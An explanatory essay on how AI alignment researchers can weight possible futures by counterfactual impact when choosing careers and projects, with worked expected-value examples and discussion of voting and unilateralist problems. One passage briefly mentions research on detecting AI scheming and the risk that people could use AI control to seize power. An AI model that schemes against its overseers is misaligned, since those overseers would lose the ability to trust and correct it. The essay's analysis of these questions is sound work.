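# Weighting Possible Worlds by Counterfactual Impact in AI Alignment Careers and Research

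## Choosing alignment work when the future is uncertain

People who work on AI alignment disagree about how hard the problem is and how many years remain to solve it, so anyone choosing a project or career in the field does so without knowing which future they are preparing for. One way to choose is to weight possible worlds by counterfactual impact, which means giving most attention to the futures in which one's own work would change what happens, even if other futures seem more likely.

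Suppose a researcher has funding for one year and is considering three scenarios. She puts 50% on alignment being easy, meaning that AI companies will solve it anyway while making products that work. She puts 35% on it being hopeless, meaning that no research anyone could finish in time would be enough. The remaining 15% goes to a case in between, where good research could change the outcome. Her technical project would add nothing in the first two cases. She has to decide whether to plan her year around the third, the only one her work could affect, even though she thinks it is 85% likely not to happen.

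The alignment problem is the problem of building AI systems that do what people want and keep doing it as they become more capable. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes building powerful AIs safely in terms of two things people would need to control, the AIs' motivations and the options available to them. Alignment researchers worry that a very capable system with the wrong motivations and too many options could do irreversible damage.

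### The basic terms

A credence is how probable a person thinks something is, expressed as a number from 0 to 1. The researcher's credence in the intermediate case is 0.15, so she would think $15 a fair price for a ticket that pays $100 if that case comes true. Her credence depends on her evidence and how she interprets it, so a colleague with different evidence could reasonably have a different one.

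P(doom) is a credence too. It is the probability a person assigns to advanced AI leading to human extinction or a comparable catastrophe, so someone with a P(doom) of 0.2 thinks there is a one-in-five chance of this. People outside the field easily mistake such figures for estimates of how likely the event really is, when they measure how strongly someone believes it will happen. The Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong*, an essay on this confusion, gives the example of an investment strategist who told CNBC that it was 50/50 whether AI would destroy humanity by mid-century. A bare P(doom) also leaves its assumptions unstated. One person may assume that governments do nothing special about AI, while another may include the response she expects, so their figures can differ even if they agree about the facts.

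In this debate, a world is one complete way things might be. There are too many of these to consider one by one, so people group them into scenarios and call each group a world too, as in "the easy world". A person who assigns a credence to each world can calculate an action's expected value by multiplying the value of its outcome in each world by the credence in that world, then adding the results. A project with a 10% chance of saving 50 lives, and no effect otherwise, has an expected value of 5 lives. The project would save either 50 lives or none, but people can use the expected value to compare it with other projects.

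Much of what people accomplish would have happened without them, so valuing an action means considering its counterfactual impact, which is the difference between what happens if a person acts and what would have happened otherwise. If a researcher publishes a technique in March that another group would have published in June, her counterfactual impact is making the technique available three months earlier.

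A high P(doom), the probability of an AI catastrophe, does not by itself give anybody a reason to work on alignment. The reason also depends on the chance that this particular person averts the catastrophe. *Is voting a Pascal's mugging?* (2026) separates these two probabilities. (Pascal's mugging is a thought experiment in which a stranger asks for money and offers, at minuscule odds, an astronomically large reward.) The author thinks the personal chance is high enough to matter, because most readers are at most about four introductions away from a president or the head of an AI company. A commenter objects that in AI safety a small chance of averting doom comes with a small chance of causing it. If so, counterfactual impact can be negative, and a person has to estimate its sign as well as its size.

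Leverage is the counterfactual impact of a given effort, or how much it improves the outcome, assuming a particular world is the actual one. A year of the researcher's work might raise the chance of a good outcome by one in ten thousand in the in-between case, and not at all in the easy world. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a research note on when to spend resources on making AI go well, uses the word in much the same way. There the worlds are dates at which advanced AI might arrive, and leverage is the expected impact of a strategy if a given date turns out to be right.

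How much leverage a world offers therefore depends on the kind of effort. Forethought's note gives the example of outreach to high school and college students, which looks much less valuable if AI takes over AI research by the end of 2027 than if this happens in 2035 or 2045, since the students need years to become useful. Similarly, the researcher's hopeless world is hopeless for technical research like hers, but a campaign to slow down AI development might still achieve something in it.

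A person's AI timelines are their probability distribution over when AI with a stated capability will arrive. For example, someone might put a 20% chance on AI that can do AI research without human help arriving by the end of 2028, 50% by the end of 2033, and 80% by the end of 2045. The capability has to be stated because a person can expect automated AI research in one year and large effects on the wider world much later. In conversation, people often reduce the distribution to a single year or a label such as "short timelines". In *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) argues against doing this when making plans. He writes that nobody knows when AI will begin to transform the world, and that nobody should be sure, because there isn't enough evidence.

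### How the debate developed

Most of the argument has taken place in essays and comment threads on two websites, LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum. The main dates are these:

- **26 November 2017.** The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies alignment, publishes a dialogue by its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve* (2017). One character, on hearing how poor her chances are, wonders whether to assume that the bad news is false, since she could hardly win if it were true. The curve in the title is S-shaped: the chance of success rises steeply with improvements in a project when it is near 50%, and hardly moves when it is near 0% or 100%.
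- **April 2022.** On April 1, and only partly in jest, Yudkowsky proposes that people who see almost no hope should aim to "die with dignity", which he defines as improving humanity's odds of survival by however little. Within days Jeffrey Ladish (2022), in *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, offers a different slogan. An out, in card games, is an unlikely draw that would still win the game, and here it means an unlikely route to a good outcome.
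- **21 May 2023.** A post on both forums recommends that people weight by impact instead of conditioning on it. The author wants planners to estimate how plausible a scenario is and how much they could change in it as two separate numbers, and only then to combine them.
- **22 January 2026.** Forethought compares the leverage available if AI research becomes fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045, in what it describes as a rough note.
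- **18 March 2026.** Ord publishes *Broad Timelines*.
- **6 August 2026.** The podcast 80,000 Hours releases an interview with Ord, which Wiblin (2026), in *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, introduces and summarizes. Ord grants that work aimed at short timelines has special advantages, among them that it is more concrete and more neglected. According to Wiblin, he still prefers a balanced portfolio of approaches.

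In 2017 and 2022, the writers were mainly concerned with how people facing terrible odds alter their own thinking in order to keep going. Ladish even held that he and Yudkowsky were recommending the same strategy, and that their slogans differed in the mindset each would produce. The 2023 post shifted the focus to method, which made the later estimates possible. Forethought's researchers estimate the leverage for each arrival date without considering how likely that date is, an approach that makes sense only for someone who intends to factor in the probabilities afterwards.

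### Loose names for one practice, or for two

The practice of weighting possible worlds by counterfactual impact has no standard name. People speak of conditioning on impact, playing to their outs, marginal futures, or "action-relevant" or "decision-relevant" scenarios. Another label, "actionable probability measure", has no identifiable originator. *Different senses of alignment by default*, an essay that sorts opinions about how hard alignment is, uses "affectable worlds" for the scenarios where human choices make the most difference. LessWrong's automated filter rejected that essay under a rule against text written with the help of language models, so it serves here only as an example of how people use such terms.

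The essay uses the phrase for two different procedures. One is a formula that multiplies the probability of each world by the value and the tractability of intervening there, so every world stays in the sum, but less promising ones count for less. The other appears a few lines earlier, where the author addresses people who agree to act as if they lived in the world where alignment is tractable. For that purpose, they ignore all other worlds. A reader who meets "affectable worlds" or "decision-relevant scenarios" elsewhere cannot tell from the words alone which procedure the writer means.

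"Actionable probability measure" can be misunderstood in a different way. In mathematics, a probability measure is a rule that assigns numbers to sets of possibilities, with a total of one. Here the term refers to planning weights, each of which is the credence in a world multiplied by the leverage there, rescaled so that all the weights sum to one. These weights follow the arithmetic of probabilities but don't represent anyone's beliefs about what will happen. For example, the researcher with the one-year grant has no leverage in the easy world or the hopeless one, so her planning weight on the case in between is 1, while her credence in it is still 0.15. If she told a colleague that this case had "probability one for practical purposes", the colleague might reasonably think she had changed her mind about alignment.

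### Three positions and what divides them

Three answers to the researcher's problem recur in the debate, and each fits in a sentence.

- Weighting by impact: decide with planning weights over all worlds, so that each one counts according to both how likely it is and how much one could do there.
- Conditioning on impact: set aside every world where one makes little difference, and plan as if one of the rest were actual.
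- Planning on the mainline: keep one's plans inside the course of events one thinks most likely, however discouraging it is, and stay ready to use any unexpected good luck.

For the researcher as described so far, weighting and conditioning give the same advice because her leverage outside the case in between is exactly zero, but real estimates are seldom so clear-cut. Suppose she decides that the easy world is not quite safe and that her project has a little leverage there. If she weights, she would now give that world some share of her plan, possibly a large one, since she thinks it more than three times as likely as the case in between, whereas if she conditions, she might go on ignoring it. If she planned on the mainline, she would plan for the easy world from the start, and so perhaps work on another problem with AI, such as deliberate misuse, instead of alignment. Planning on the mainline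 can apply to hopeful expectations as well as bleak ones, though people associate it with Yudkowsky, whose own mainline is catastrophe.

The first disagreement is over whether reweighting distorts beliefs. In principle, a person can give the same world a credence of 0.15 and a planning weight of 1 without contradiction. Whether people can keep the two separate over years of work, among colleagues who plan the same way, is as much a psychological question as a mathematical one. Disagreement about this is the main difference between those who plan on the mainline and everyone else.

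They also disagree about which levels of alignment difficulty make research worthwhile. The researcher assumed that only the middle levels do. Someone else might think that the middle is very narrow, that it lies where she has put "easy" or "hopeless", or that some kinds of work still help in worlds near the hopeless end. Anyone who wants to weight worlds or condition on some of them needs a view on this, because they need estimates of leverage to calculate the weights or to decide which worlds to set aside.

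The remaining dispute is whether early or late arrival of advanced AI offers more leverage. If it arrives early, fewer people will have worked on the problem, and each may have more influence. If it arrives late, there is time to train researchers, raise money, understand the situation better and get results from ten-year projects. Forethought's researchers conclude that the answer depends on what a person is trying to improve and whether they contribute labor or money. The answer can determine whether someone spends the next two years on a degree or a job.

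## Multiplying each world's probability by the difference one can make

Planning weights come from ordinary expected-value arithmetic. Someone choosing between two projects can calculate the expected value of each and subtract one from the other. The weights break that difference down by world, so she can see how much each one contributes.

### From two expected values to one difference

The two options, a and b, might be two research projects, or one project and whatever the person would do instead. P(w) is her credence in a world w, and U(a, w) is how good the outcome is if she chooses a and w is the actual world. The expected value of a, or EV(a), is the sum of P(w) × U(a, w) over all the worlds. The statistician Leonard Savage made this rule central to his 1954 theory of choice, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* states it in nearly the same notation.

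Both sums use the same credences, so subtracting them world by world gives

EV(a) − EV(b) = Σ P(w) × D(w), where D(w) = U(a, w) − U(b, w).

The sign Σ means "add up over all the worlds". D(w) is the difference the choice makes in world w. It is positive where a does better, negative where b does better, and zero where both lead to the same result. If b is what would have happened without her, D(w) is the leverage of a in that world.

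For the researcher with the one-year grant, D is nonzero only in the in-between case, so her project is worth her credence of 0.15 times her leverage of 0.0001, or 15 chances in a million. The other 85% of her credence adds nothing to the sum and matters only because it leaves just 15% for the case where she can help.

### Worlds where the choice changes nothing

Any world with D(w) = 0 adds nothing to the sum, however probable it is, so it drops out of the comparison. Savage had a separate argument for this step, which he called the sure-thing principle. *The Sure-Thing Principle* (Baccelli and Hartmann, 2023) quotes the story he used to introduce it. A businessman considering buying a property believes that the coming presidential election affects how attractive it is. He decides that he would buy if he knew the Democrat was going to win, and that he would also buy if he knew the Republican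 was. He concludes that he should buy now, without knowing who will win. Savage thought that hardly any other principle of decision was so readily accepted.

Savage used the story to motivate several formal axioms, of which P2 is the one that lets a person ignore worlds her choice doesn't affect. If two acts lead to the same outcome in some group of worlds, P2 requires her to keep the same preference between the acts when that shared outcome changes to another shared outcome. So if neither of the projects the researcher is considering would affect the easy world, she can choose between them without deciding whether life there would be wonderful or merely pleasant. Most decision theorists now use "sure-thing principle" to mean P2 alone, but Baccelli and Hartmann point out that Savage's idea also covered an axiom called P3, under which someone who prefers one prize to another keeps that preference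 whichever event the prize depends on.

Many people violate P2. The economist Maurice Allais showed this in the early 1950s with a pair of choices, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a version with 100 numbered tickets. In the first choice, one option pays $2,400 whichever ticket comes up. The other pays nothing on ticket 1, $2,500 on tickets 2 to 34, and $2,400 on tickets 35 to 100. Many people take the certain $2,400. The second choice is the same except that tickets 35 to 100 pay nothing under either option, and here many people prefer the gamble on $2,500. Within each choice, tickets 35 to 100 pay the same under both options, so under P2 they should not affect the decision. The two choices are identical on the remaining tickets, so P2 requires the same preference in both.

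People who switch can reply that giving up a sure $2,400 is worse than giving up a 34% chance of it. If that is reasonable, worlds that a project cannot affect may still matter to its value, because they determine whether it would make a good outcome certain or only somewhat more likely. Alignment projects rarely offer certainty, so the objection is weaker for them than for Allais's lottery.

### What may count as a world

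The subtraction used the same P(w) for both options, which is valid only if choosing a instead of b does not change the probability of any world. Savage's theory meets this condition by definition, because its "states" of the world are the features that the person choosing cannot control (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy).

The technical difficulty of alignment passes this test, and for most people so does the date on which some company builds a given system, but whether humanity survives fails it. Suppose the researcher sorts all futures into those where humanity survives and those where it dies out. Her work doesn't change who lives within either group, so D is zero in both and her project looks worthless. The formula omits the effect her work would have, which is to move probability from the second group to the first. To count that effect, she would have to go back to the two full sums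 and use one set of credences for a and another for b.

This line is easy to cross when planning around dates. Ladish (2023), in *When you plan according to your AI timelines*, asked whether to plan for his median future or for the median future in which alignment eventually succeeds. He gave a 70% chance that AI far more powerful than human civilization would arrive within 20 years. But he put the median for successful futures at around 30 years, because he expected that in most of them people would gain time, either by agreeing to hold off or by using a more limited AI to negotiate a delay. He noted that those extra years exist mainly because somebody worked for them. A person who assumed she had 30 years and skipped that work would be relying on a delay that her own choice made less likely.

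Jackson Wagner, replying to Ladish, recommended planning for the futures where humanity only just survives, just as a vote counts for more in a close election. The comparison is helpful because no voter controls how the others vote. A tie among the others therefore counts as a possible world, and in that world the remaining voter decides the outcome. To find out what her vote is worth, she still has to multiply the difference it would make by the probability of a tie.

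### Turning the differences into weights

Let Z be the sum of P(w) × |D(w)| over all the worlds, where the vertical bars are an instruction to ignore any minus sign. The planning weight of a world is then

Q(w) = P(w) × |D(w)| / Z.

Dividing by Z makes the weights sum to one. If Z is zero, the two options are equally good in every world the person considers possible.

The gap in expected value is easy to recover from the weights. By definition, P(w) × |D(w)| equals Z × Q(w). A world where a is better therefore adds Z × Q(w) to the original sum, and a world where b is better subtracts Z × Q(w) from it. Collecting the terms gives

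EV(a) − EV(b) = Z × (total weight of the worlds where a is better − total weight of the worlds where b is better).

Option a is better exactly when more than half of the planning weight lies in worlds that favor it. Z affects the size of the advantage but not which option is better.

### Three worlds and two projects

Suppose a research group must choose between project M, which suits a middle world where alignment is difficult but solvable, and project H, which suits a hard one. The table shows how many percentage points each project would add to the chance that humanity survives. No real group is likely to have effects this large, but dividing every figure in the table by a thousand would not change the choice.

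| | Easy world | Middle world | Hard world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points added by M | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Points added by H | 0 | 0.5 | 2 |
| D (M minus H) | 0 | 4.5 | −2 |
| Credences at first | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Planning weights at first | 0 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Credences later | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Planning weights later | 0 | 0.43 | 0.57 |

With the first credences, M is worth 0.2 × 5 = 1.0 points and H is worth 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 2 = 0.7, so M is better by 0.3. The planning weights give the same result. Z is 0.2 × 4.5 + 0.3 × 2 = 1.5, with 0.9 from the middle world and 0.6 from the hard world. Their weights are therefore 0.6 and 0.4, and M's lead is 1.5 × (0.6 − 0.4) = 0.3.

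Suppose the group gets discouraging news and moves 0.3 of its credence from the easy world to the hard one. M is still worth 1.0, but H is now worth 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 2 = 1.3, so the group should switch to H even though neither project has changed. With credence in the middle world fixed at 0.2, the group should switch once its credence in the hard world passes 0.45.

If the group had planned only for the middle world, because its best project does the most good there, it would have chosen M both times, since 5 is more than 0.5. After the bad news, M would yield 0.3 points less than H, a loss of nearly a quarter of what H offers. Planning for whichever world has the most weight is safer, but it can also lead to the wrong choice when there are more than two worlds. If a is better in one world with a weight of 0.4, and b is better in two worlds with weights of 0.3 each, then b is the better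 choice.

### Weighting along a scale

*Weight by Impact*, a post of 21 May 2023 by the forum member vaniver, recommended this method and presented it as an old idea from decision theory. Its main example replaces separate worlds with a continuous scale of society's appetite for AI regulation, from 0 to 10. Plausibility is highest at the low end and falls in a straight line to zero at 10. Middle values are the most tractable, because any regulation that passes will be inadequate if there is too little appetite, and adequate regulation will pass without help if there is a great deal.

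To quantify tractability, vaniver uses the steepness of a logistic curve centered on 5, with the same S-shape as in MIRI's dialogue. Multiplying plausibility by tractability at every point gives a hump with a thicker tail on the left. According to the post, the hump peaks at about 4.6, and two thirds of the available impact lies between 4 and 6, although the true value has only a 20% chance of being in that range.

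The 20% is correct, but no single logistic curve produces the other two figures. The post describes the curve as having "a scale of 1.5". In statistics, a scale of 1.5 means dividing the distance from the center by 1.5, which makes the curve gentle. Some people write the curve with a slope instead, and a slope of 1.5 means multiplying the distance by 1.5, which makes it steep. Working the example through both ways, and once more with a scale of 1, gives these results:

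| Logistic curve | Peak of the weighted curve | Share of impact between 4 and 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Slope of 1.5 | 4.8 | 64% |
| Scale of 1.5 | 4.2 | 35% |
| Scale of 1 | 4.6 | 47% |

The steep curve places close to the post's two thirds of the impact between 4 and 6, but its peak is too near the center. With a scale of 1, the peak matches the post's, but less than half of the impact falls between 4 and 6.

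The post's main point holds for all three curves. An appetite of 2 and an appetite of 8 are equally tractable, but 2 is four times as plausible and so gets four times the weight. Someone who looked only at tractability would prepare equally for both. How narrow a plan should be depends on the curve. A planner who prepares only for values between 4 and 6 covers most of the impact available to her under the steep curve, but misses almost two thirds of it under the gentle one. She therefore needs to estimate roughly how quickly her influence fades as conditions move away from the middle, which is hard for something like political appetite.

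*Weight by Impact* also gives a reason to keep thinking about worlds that currently have little weight. Suppose someone has spent most of her effort on a highly tractable world with a 5% chance of being actual, and then a world with a 10% chance becomes just as tractable. Working on the second world now has twice the expected impact, so she might switch to it entirely. She is more likely to notice the change if she has already spent some time exploring that world.

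### New weights for every comparison

D(w) is a difference between two particular options, so the weights change when either option does, even if the group's beliefs stay the same. With the first set of credences in the example, comparing M with doing nothing puts all the weight on the middle world. Comparing H with doing nothing puts 0.14 on the middle world and 0.86 on the hard one. Comparing M with H puts 0.6 on the middle world and 0.4 on the hard one.

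No single set of planning weights therefore works for every decision. A technical researcher might calculate that 90% of her weight lies in worlds where alignment is moderately difficult, and tell a colleague who works on policy that these are "the worlds that matter". But the colleague's work might have most of its effect in worlds where technical research fails and only a long delay would help. He can use her credences if he agrees with them, but he has to estimate how much difference his own work would make in each world.

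The same weights would work for several projects if the projects' benefits were in the same proportion in every world, for example if one project always did half as much good as another. But then the one that did more good would be the better choice whatever the credences were, so nobody would need weights to choose between them.

The weights also depend on how finely a person divides up the possibilities. The 5 points that M adds in the middle world might be the average of a 15-point gain in one half of that world and a 5-point loss in the other. If the group treats the halves as separate worlds with credences of 0.1 each, M is still worth 1.5 − 0.5 = 1.0 points compared with doing nothing. But Z doubles from 1.0 to 2.0, and a quarter of the planning weight now falls on the world where M causes a loss.

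### Keeping track of harm

Planning weights use absolute values, so a world where a project would do harm gets as much weight as one where it would do an equal amount of good. This is useful for deciding what to investigate, since both worlds bear on the decision. But it leads to mistakes if the planner forgets which worlds count against the project.

The group might also consider a publicity campaign. It would add 4 points in the middle world but subtract 1 in the easy world, because it would frighten governments into an AI race they would otherwise have avoided. With the first credences, the campaign is worth 0.2 × 4 − 0.5 × 1 = 0.3 points. Someone who drops the minus sign gets 1.3 and prefers the campaign to M, even though M is worth more than three times as much.

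Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell and now works at the AI company Anthropic, thinks almost any work on AI could turn out to be harmful. In *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, an October 2025 interview by 80,000 Hours, he gives the example of research on detecting and preventing scheming by AIs. This research might draw people away from a different approach that would have worked, or it might succeed only partly and convince everyone that the problem is solved. The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, adds that a group of people might use better control over AI to seize power, and Karnofsky agrees.

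Wiblin and Karnofsky also discuss how likely such work is to help if it has any effect. Wiblin suggests odds of about 60/40 for alignment and security work if people judge it in 20 to 50 years, and perhaps 51/49 if they judge it by its effects over a billion years. Karnofsky mostly accepts the first figure for work with modest aims, but expects the odds to be closer to even than 51/49 for the long-run effects that attract most people to the field.

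If a project will either help or do harm by the same amount x, its expected value is ten times higher at 60/40 odds than at 51/49. At 60/40 it is 0.6x − 0.4x = 0.2x, and at 51/49 it is 0.02x. If each way the project could turn out counts as a separate world, Z equals x at both odds, so a planner who looks only at how large the effects might be would miss this difference.

Wiblin objects that if every kind of safety work doubled in size, the result would surely be more than 51% likely to be good. Karnofsky agrees, because the errors of many projects partly cancel out. This makes the field as a whole more likely to do good, but each project is still worth 0.02x on average. Someone who chooses a single project also bears the full risk that it is harmful.

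### The lost total and the decision to enter the field

Dividing by Z makes worlds easy to compare, but it also removes information about how much is at stake in the choice. Suppose that a bad outcome would kill eight billion people. The researcher's 15 chances in a million then amount to 120,000 lives saved in expectation. If her credence in the in-between case fell from 0.15 to 0.015, that number would drop to 12,000. If she also decided that her project was only 51% likely to help and 49% likely to do equal harm, it would drop to 240. In all three cases, all of her planning weight would be on the in-between case.

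*Weight by Impact* uses a losing card player to illustrate the problem. Resigning can't help her win the match, but it would free her to do something she enjoys more. She values winning at $100 and resigning early at $1, so she should resign once her chance of winning falls below 1%. If she thinks only about how she could still win, she will keep playing no matter how small that chance becomes.

She could not tell from planning weights when to take the dollar, either. Suppose she can play for an ace or a king, and wins if the card she played for comes up. The chances are 20% for the ace and 10% for the king early in the match, and 0.2% and 0.1% late in the match. The weights are two thirds and one third both times, and the ace is always the better card to play for. But playing for it is worth $20 early on and only 20 cents later, when she should take the dollar instead.

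Someone deciding whether to work on alignment at all also needs to estimate how much good she would do there compared with her next-best option, because knowing which worlds to focus on within the field doesn't settle whether she should enter it. *Expected impact of a career in AI safety* estimates the expected value of such a career in a table covering several sets of opinions about AI and the long-term future. It concludes that the work looks extremely valuable unless a person holds an unusual combination of confident beliefs, such as that the field will have plenty of staff, that it is very unlikely to achieve anything, and that humanity will almost certainly die out soon anyway.

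Part of the calculation used a 10% chance that alignment researchers would avert disaster, in cases where AI would be misaligned by default and safety work could plausibly matter. The author divided this by the expected number of researchers. A commenter pointed out that this gives the average contribution, but someone deciding whether to join needs to know the effect of adding one more person. That effect is probably smaller, since 500 researchers would have much more than half the chance of success that 1,000 would. The commenter suggested assuming that each doubling of the field's total effort cuts the remaining risk by 5% to 10%.

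For a field of 1,000 people, the average contribution is 10% divided by 1,000, or 0.01 percentage points. If the remaining risk is 90%, one more researcher of average ability lowers it by about 0.007 points if each doubling of the field cuts the risk by 5%, and by about 0.014 points if each doubling cuts it by 10%. The correction therefore matters less here than the choice between 5% and 10%, and nobody can measure which is right. The author accepted the point and added an adjustment to the spreadsheet.

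Researchers also differ greatly in how much they achieve. *Expected impact of a career in AI safety* argues that someone with no evidence about her own ability should expect to contribute the mean amount, which is higher than the median because a few people do most of the important work. One commenter thinks that people can often tell roughly how much they will contribute. On this view, a person who has published research and can get into a top PhD program should expect to contribute far more than someone without such a record, and this difference could outweigh everything else in the calculation.

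A commenter also pointed out that the totals in the table are so high largely because the future could contain an enormous number of people, which would make work on biosecurity or AI policy look extremely valuable too. The author agreed, and explained that they had mainly been comparing alignment with an ordinary career in academia. Someone choosing between alignment and biosecurity therefore can't use the table to decide, because they would need to make biosecurity option b and recalculate the difference in every world.

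In the 80,000 Hours interview, Karnofsky says AI is probably the most important thing to work on, but not by orders of magnitude, because it is hard to know whether a given effort will help or harm. He would give a lot of weight to whether someone would be happy in the work. He also warns against assuming that other careers do nothing for AI safety. When he was co-founding GiveWell, people told him the project made no sense for anyone who understood where AI was heading. He now thinks its success brought AI safety considerable benefits.

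## Planning only for the worlds where one's work can matter

Estimating leverage in every world takes a lot of work, and the estimates may be little better than guesses. Conditioning on impact is a shortcut, because a person who sets aside the worlds where she can do little has fewer estimates to make.

### When the shortcut gives the right answer

S is the set of worlds she keeps. If her choice makes no difference outside S, leaving out the other worlds doesn't change the gap between her two options. She then divides each credence in S by their total, P(S), to get each world's probability given that the actual world is in S. This makes the gap too large by a factor of 1/P(S), but the same option is still ahead.

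She can skip more of the work if her leverage is about the same in every world she keeps. Each world's planning weight is then P(w)/P(S), so she doesn't need to estimate leverage. She only has to ask which option does better in the more probable part of S.

How close to zero her leverage must be in the other worlds depends on how likely they are. The researcher with the one-year grant has leverage of 1 in 10,000 in a world with a credence of 0.15, while the worlds she ignores have a combined credence of 0.85. If another project did better than hers in those worlds by only 1.8 in 100,000, it would be worth just as much. That is less than a fifth of her leverage in the in-between case, and she could easily have dismissed it as negligible. (The group choosing between projects M and H went wrong in this way when it planned only for the middle world.)

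The shortcut also focuses her attention on worlds she can prepare for. To be useful in the in-between case, she needs to know who will be building AI, what their systems will look like and which results they could use in time. She can work this out in some detail for one kind of future, but hardly for a whole probability distribution over futures. Thinking more about the hopeless world won't help her design the project.

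The other advantage is motivation, which may matter most for people who expect catastrophe. In the comments on *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, Ladish mentions a leading alignment researcher whose motivation had suffered from Yudkowsky's constant message that every plan would fail. Another commenter, who had gone through mourning and acceptance, expected that many people who had absorbed the bad news would do better work if they thought day to day about how they could still win. These are only anecdotes, but if planning this way leads someone to do a third more work, that can make up for a modest error in her choice of project.

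### Three assumptions that pick out different worlds

People who say they are conditioning on impact may be assuming that their own work can matter, that humanity succeeds, or that their particular plan works. To see how much these assumptions differ, suppose the researcher's project relies on a technique that might stop working as AI becomes more capable. She splits her credence in the in-between case into 0.03 that the technique holds up and 0.12 that it fails. If it fails, she could still help by doing different research. She thinks humanity is certain to survive in the easy world, has a 50% chance in the in-between case whether or not the technique holds up, and has no chance in the hopeless world.

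| World | Credence | If her work can matter | If humanity succeeds | If her plan works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 50% | 0% | 87% | 0% |
| In between, technique holds up | 3% | 20% | 3% | 100% |
| In between, technique fails | 12% | 80% | 10% | 0% |
| Hopeless | 35% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

If she assumes that humanity succeeds, she will plan mostly for the easy world, where her project has nothing to fix. If she assumes that her plan works, she will never look into the other research, even though it would help in four fifths of the in-between case. She is left with the worlds that the shortcut requires only if she assumes that her work can matter.

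### Assuming that one's work can matter

A single vote changes the result of an election only if the other votes split evenly or nearly so. *The Swing Voter's Curse* (Feddersen and Pesendorfer, 1995) pointed out that such a split is also evidence, because it depends on what the other voters know. In the paper's example, people choose between keeping the status quo and adopting an alternative that may be costly. Everyone prefers the status quo if the cost is high and the alternative if it is low. At least one voter knows the cost, and the rest think it is 90% likely to be high.

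Suppose all the uninformed voters choose the status quo, which seems the obvious choice. If the cost is high, the informed voters choose it too, and no single vote matters. An uninformed voter can therefore affect the result only if the cost is low and the informed voters have chosen the alternative. So she should vote for the alternative, even though she thinks it is 90% likely to be worse. But if all the uninformed voters reasoned this way, each would have reason to switch back.

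Their solution is to abstain and let the informed voters decide. If the other uninformed voters abstain, an uninformed voter's ballot can matter only when there is exactly one informed voter, and then only by canceling that person's vote. Fey and Kim (2000), in a comment also titled *The Swing Voter's Curse*, addressed an error in the paper's formal analysis, but anyone can check this example by hand.

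A researcher whose paper would make all the difference is in a similar position, since nobody else has written it. The LessWrong post *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* considers several researchers who could each publish a paper that might do harm. They all start out thinking that publishing is equally likely to be good or bad, and then each forms a private impression. Suppose there are five researchers, each right 75% of the time, and one has a favorable impression. Based on her impression alone, publishing is 75% likely to be good. If the other four have kept silent because their impressions were unfavorable, the probability falls to 1 in 28, or less than 4%.

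The post builds on *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, in which Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) showed that when any one of several well-meaning people can take a step that affects everybody, the most optimistic person will take it too often. One remedy they consider is for each person to estimate the step's value assuming everyone else has decided against it, though they question how practical this is. In one of their models, people's errors of judgment are as large as the real variation in how good such steps are. If only one person can act, she should go ahead whenever her estimate is above zero. If two people can act, each should go ahead only if her estimate is at least 0.54 standard deviations above zero, and if four can, the threshold rises to a full standard deviation.

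How much the others' silence means depends on the reason for it. If all five researchers follow the argument and keep quiet whatever they privately think, their silence carries no information, and each has only her own impression to rely on. The post's mathematical solution is for each researcher who likes the idea to publish with a fixed probability, about 15% for 15 researchers who are each right 75% of the time. Its author thinks they would do much better to talk and take a majority vote. In real research, a project may also have been left undone because nobody has thought of it or had the money for it, and then the silence isn't evidence against it. Someone who believes she has found a neglected project can often ask her colleagues why they aren't working on it.

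For one researcher's work to avert a catastrophe, somebody must also have been about to build a misaligned AI, and they must have been willing to use her results. In a 2022 comment on Trammell's *Which World Gets Saved* (2018), Lukas Gloor argues that if alignment research matters most where people would otherwise build misaligned systems, it is more valuable when combined with efforts to spread concern about safety and to put safety-minded teams in the lead. Another commenter gives an example from biosecurity. If a program against bioterrorism prevents extinction, there must have been people willing and able to cause it. They could turn to another technology next, so a defense against any such attacker might be a better investment than one specific to current biology.

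Trammell's own argument is about how good the future would be after someone prevents a catastrophe. If humanity may be incurably violent, then preventing a deliberate nuclear war disproportionately saves violent worlds. An asteroid threatens peaceful and violent worlds alike, so deflecting it saves an average world. Gloor often uses this kind of reasoning but isn't sure it has ever given him a useful conclusion, and he finds it "a bit fishy" to imagine only the worlds where one's contribution is pivotal.

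People are not very good at drawing such inferences. *Failures of Contingent Thinking* (2020) describes an experiment, adapted from the economists Esponda and Vespa, where the correct answer is equally likely to be red or blue. The subject gets a hint that is right two thirds of the time, then votes along with two computers whose votes depend on the answer. Both computers vote red if the answer is red, but if it is blue, each votes blue with a probability of two thirds. The subject earns $20 if the majority is right. Her vote matters only when the computers disagree, which happens only when the answer is blue. She should therefore always vote blue, even after a hint that makes red twice as likely as blue.

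Ellis and Spiegler (2026) report in *Limited belief propagation and contingent thinking* that most of Esponda and Vespa's subjects did not reason this way, though they did better when they could see the other votes first. Ellis and Spiegler's explanation is that people draw fewer conclusions from what they have merely supposed than from what they have observed. *The Swing Voter's Curse in the Laboratory* (2009) has more encouraging results. Voters adjusted for the curse, although not completely, and turnout and winning margins were close to what Feddersen and Pesendorfer's theory predicts.

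A researcher could make the same mistake as Esponda and Vespa's subjects by supposing that her work will matter without changing any of her other beliefs. She would then plan for the future she already expected, with herself in a more important role, when she should ask what would have to be different for her to have that role.

### Assuming that humanity succeeds

In 2023, Ladish asked which median future to plan for and leaned toward the one in which alignment succeeds. He expected people to have gained at least five extra years in more than 80% of such futures. He was unsure how long the decisive systems would take to arrive in them, and called his figure of 30 years a very cursory estimate. He still used his ordinary median for things he wanted to do before he died.

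His reasoning has a sensible use. By asking what most successful futures have in common, he identified something worth working on, namely buying time.

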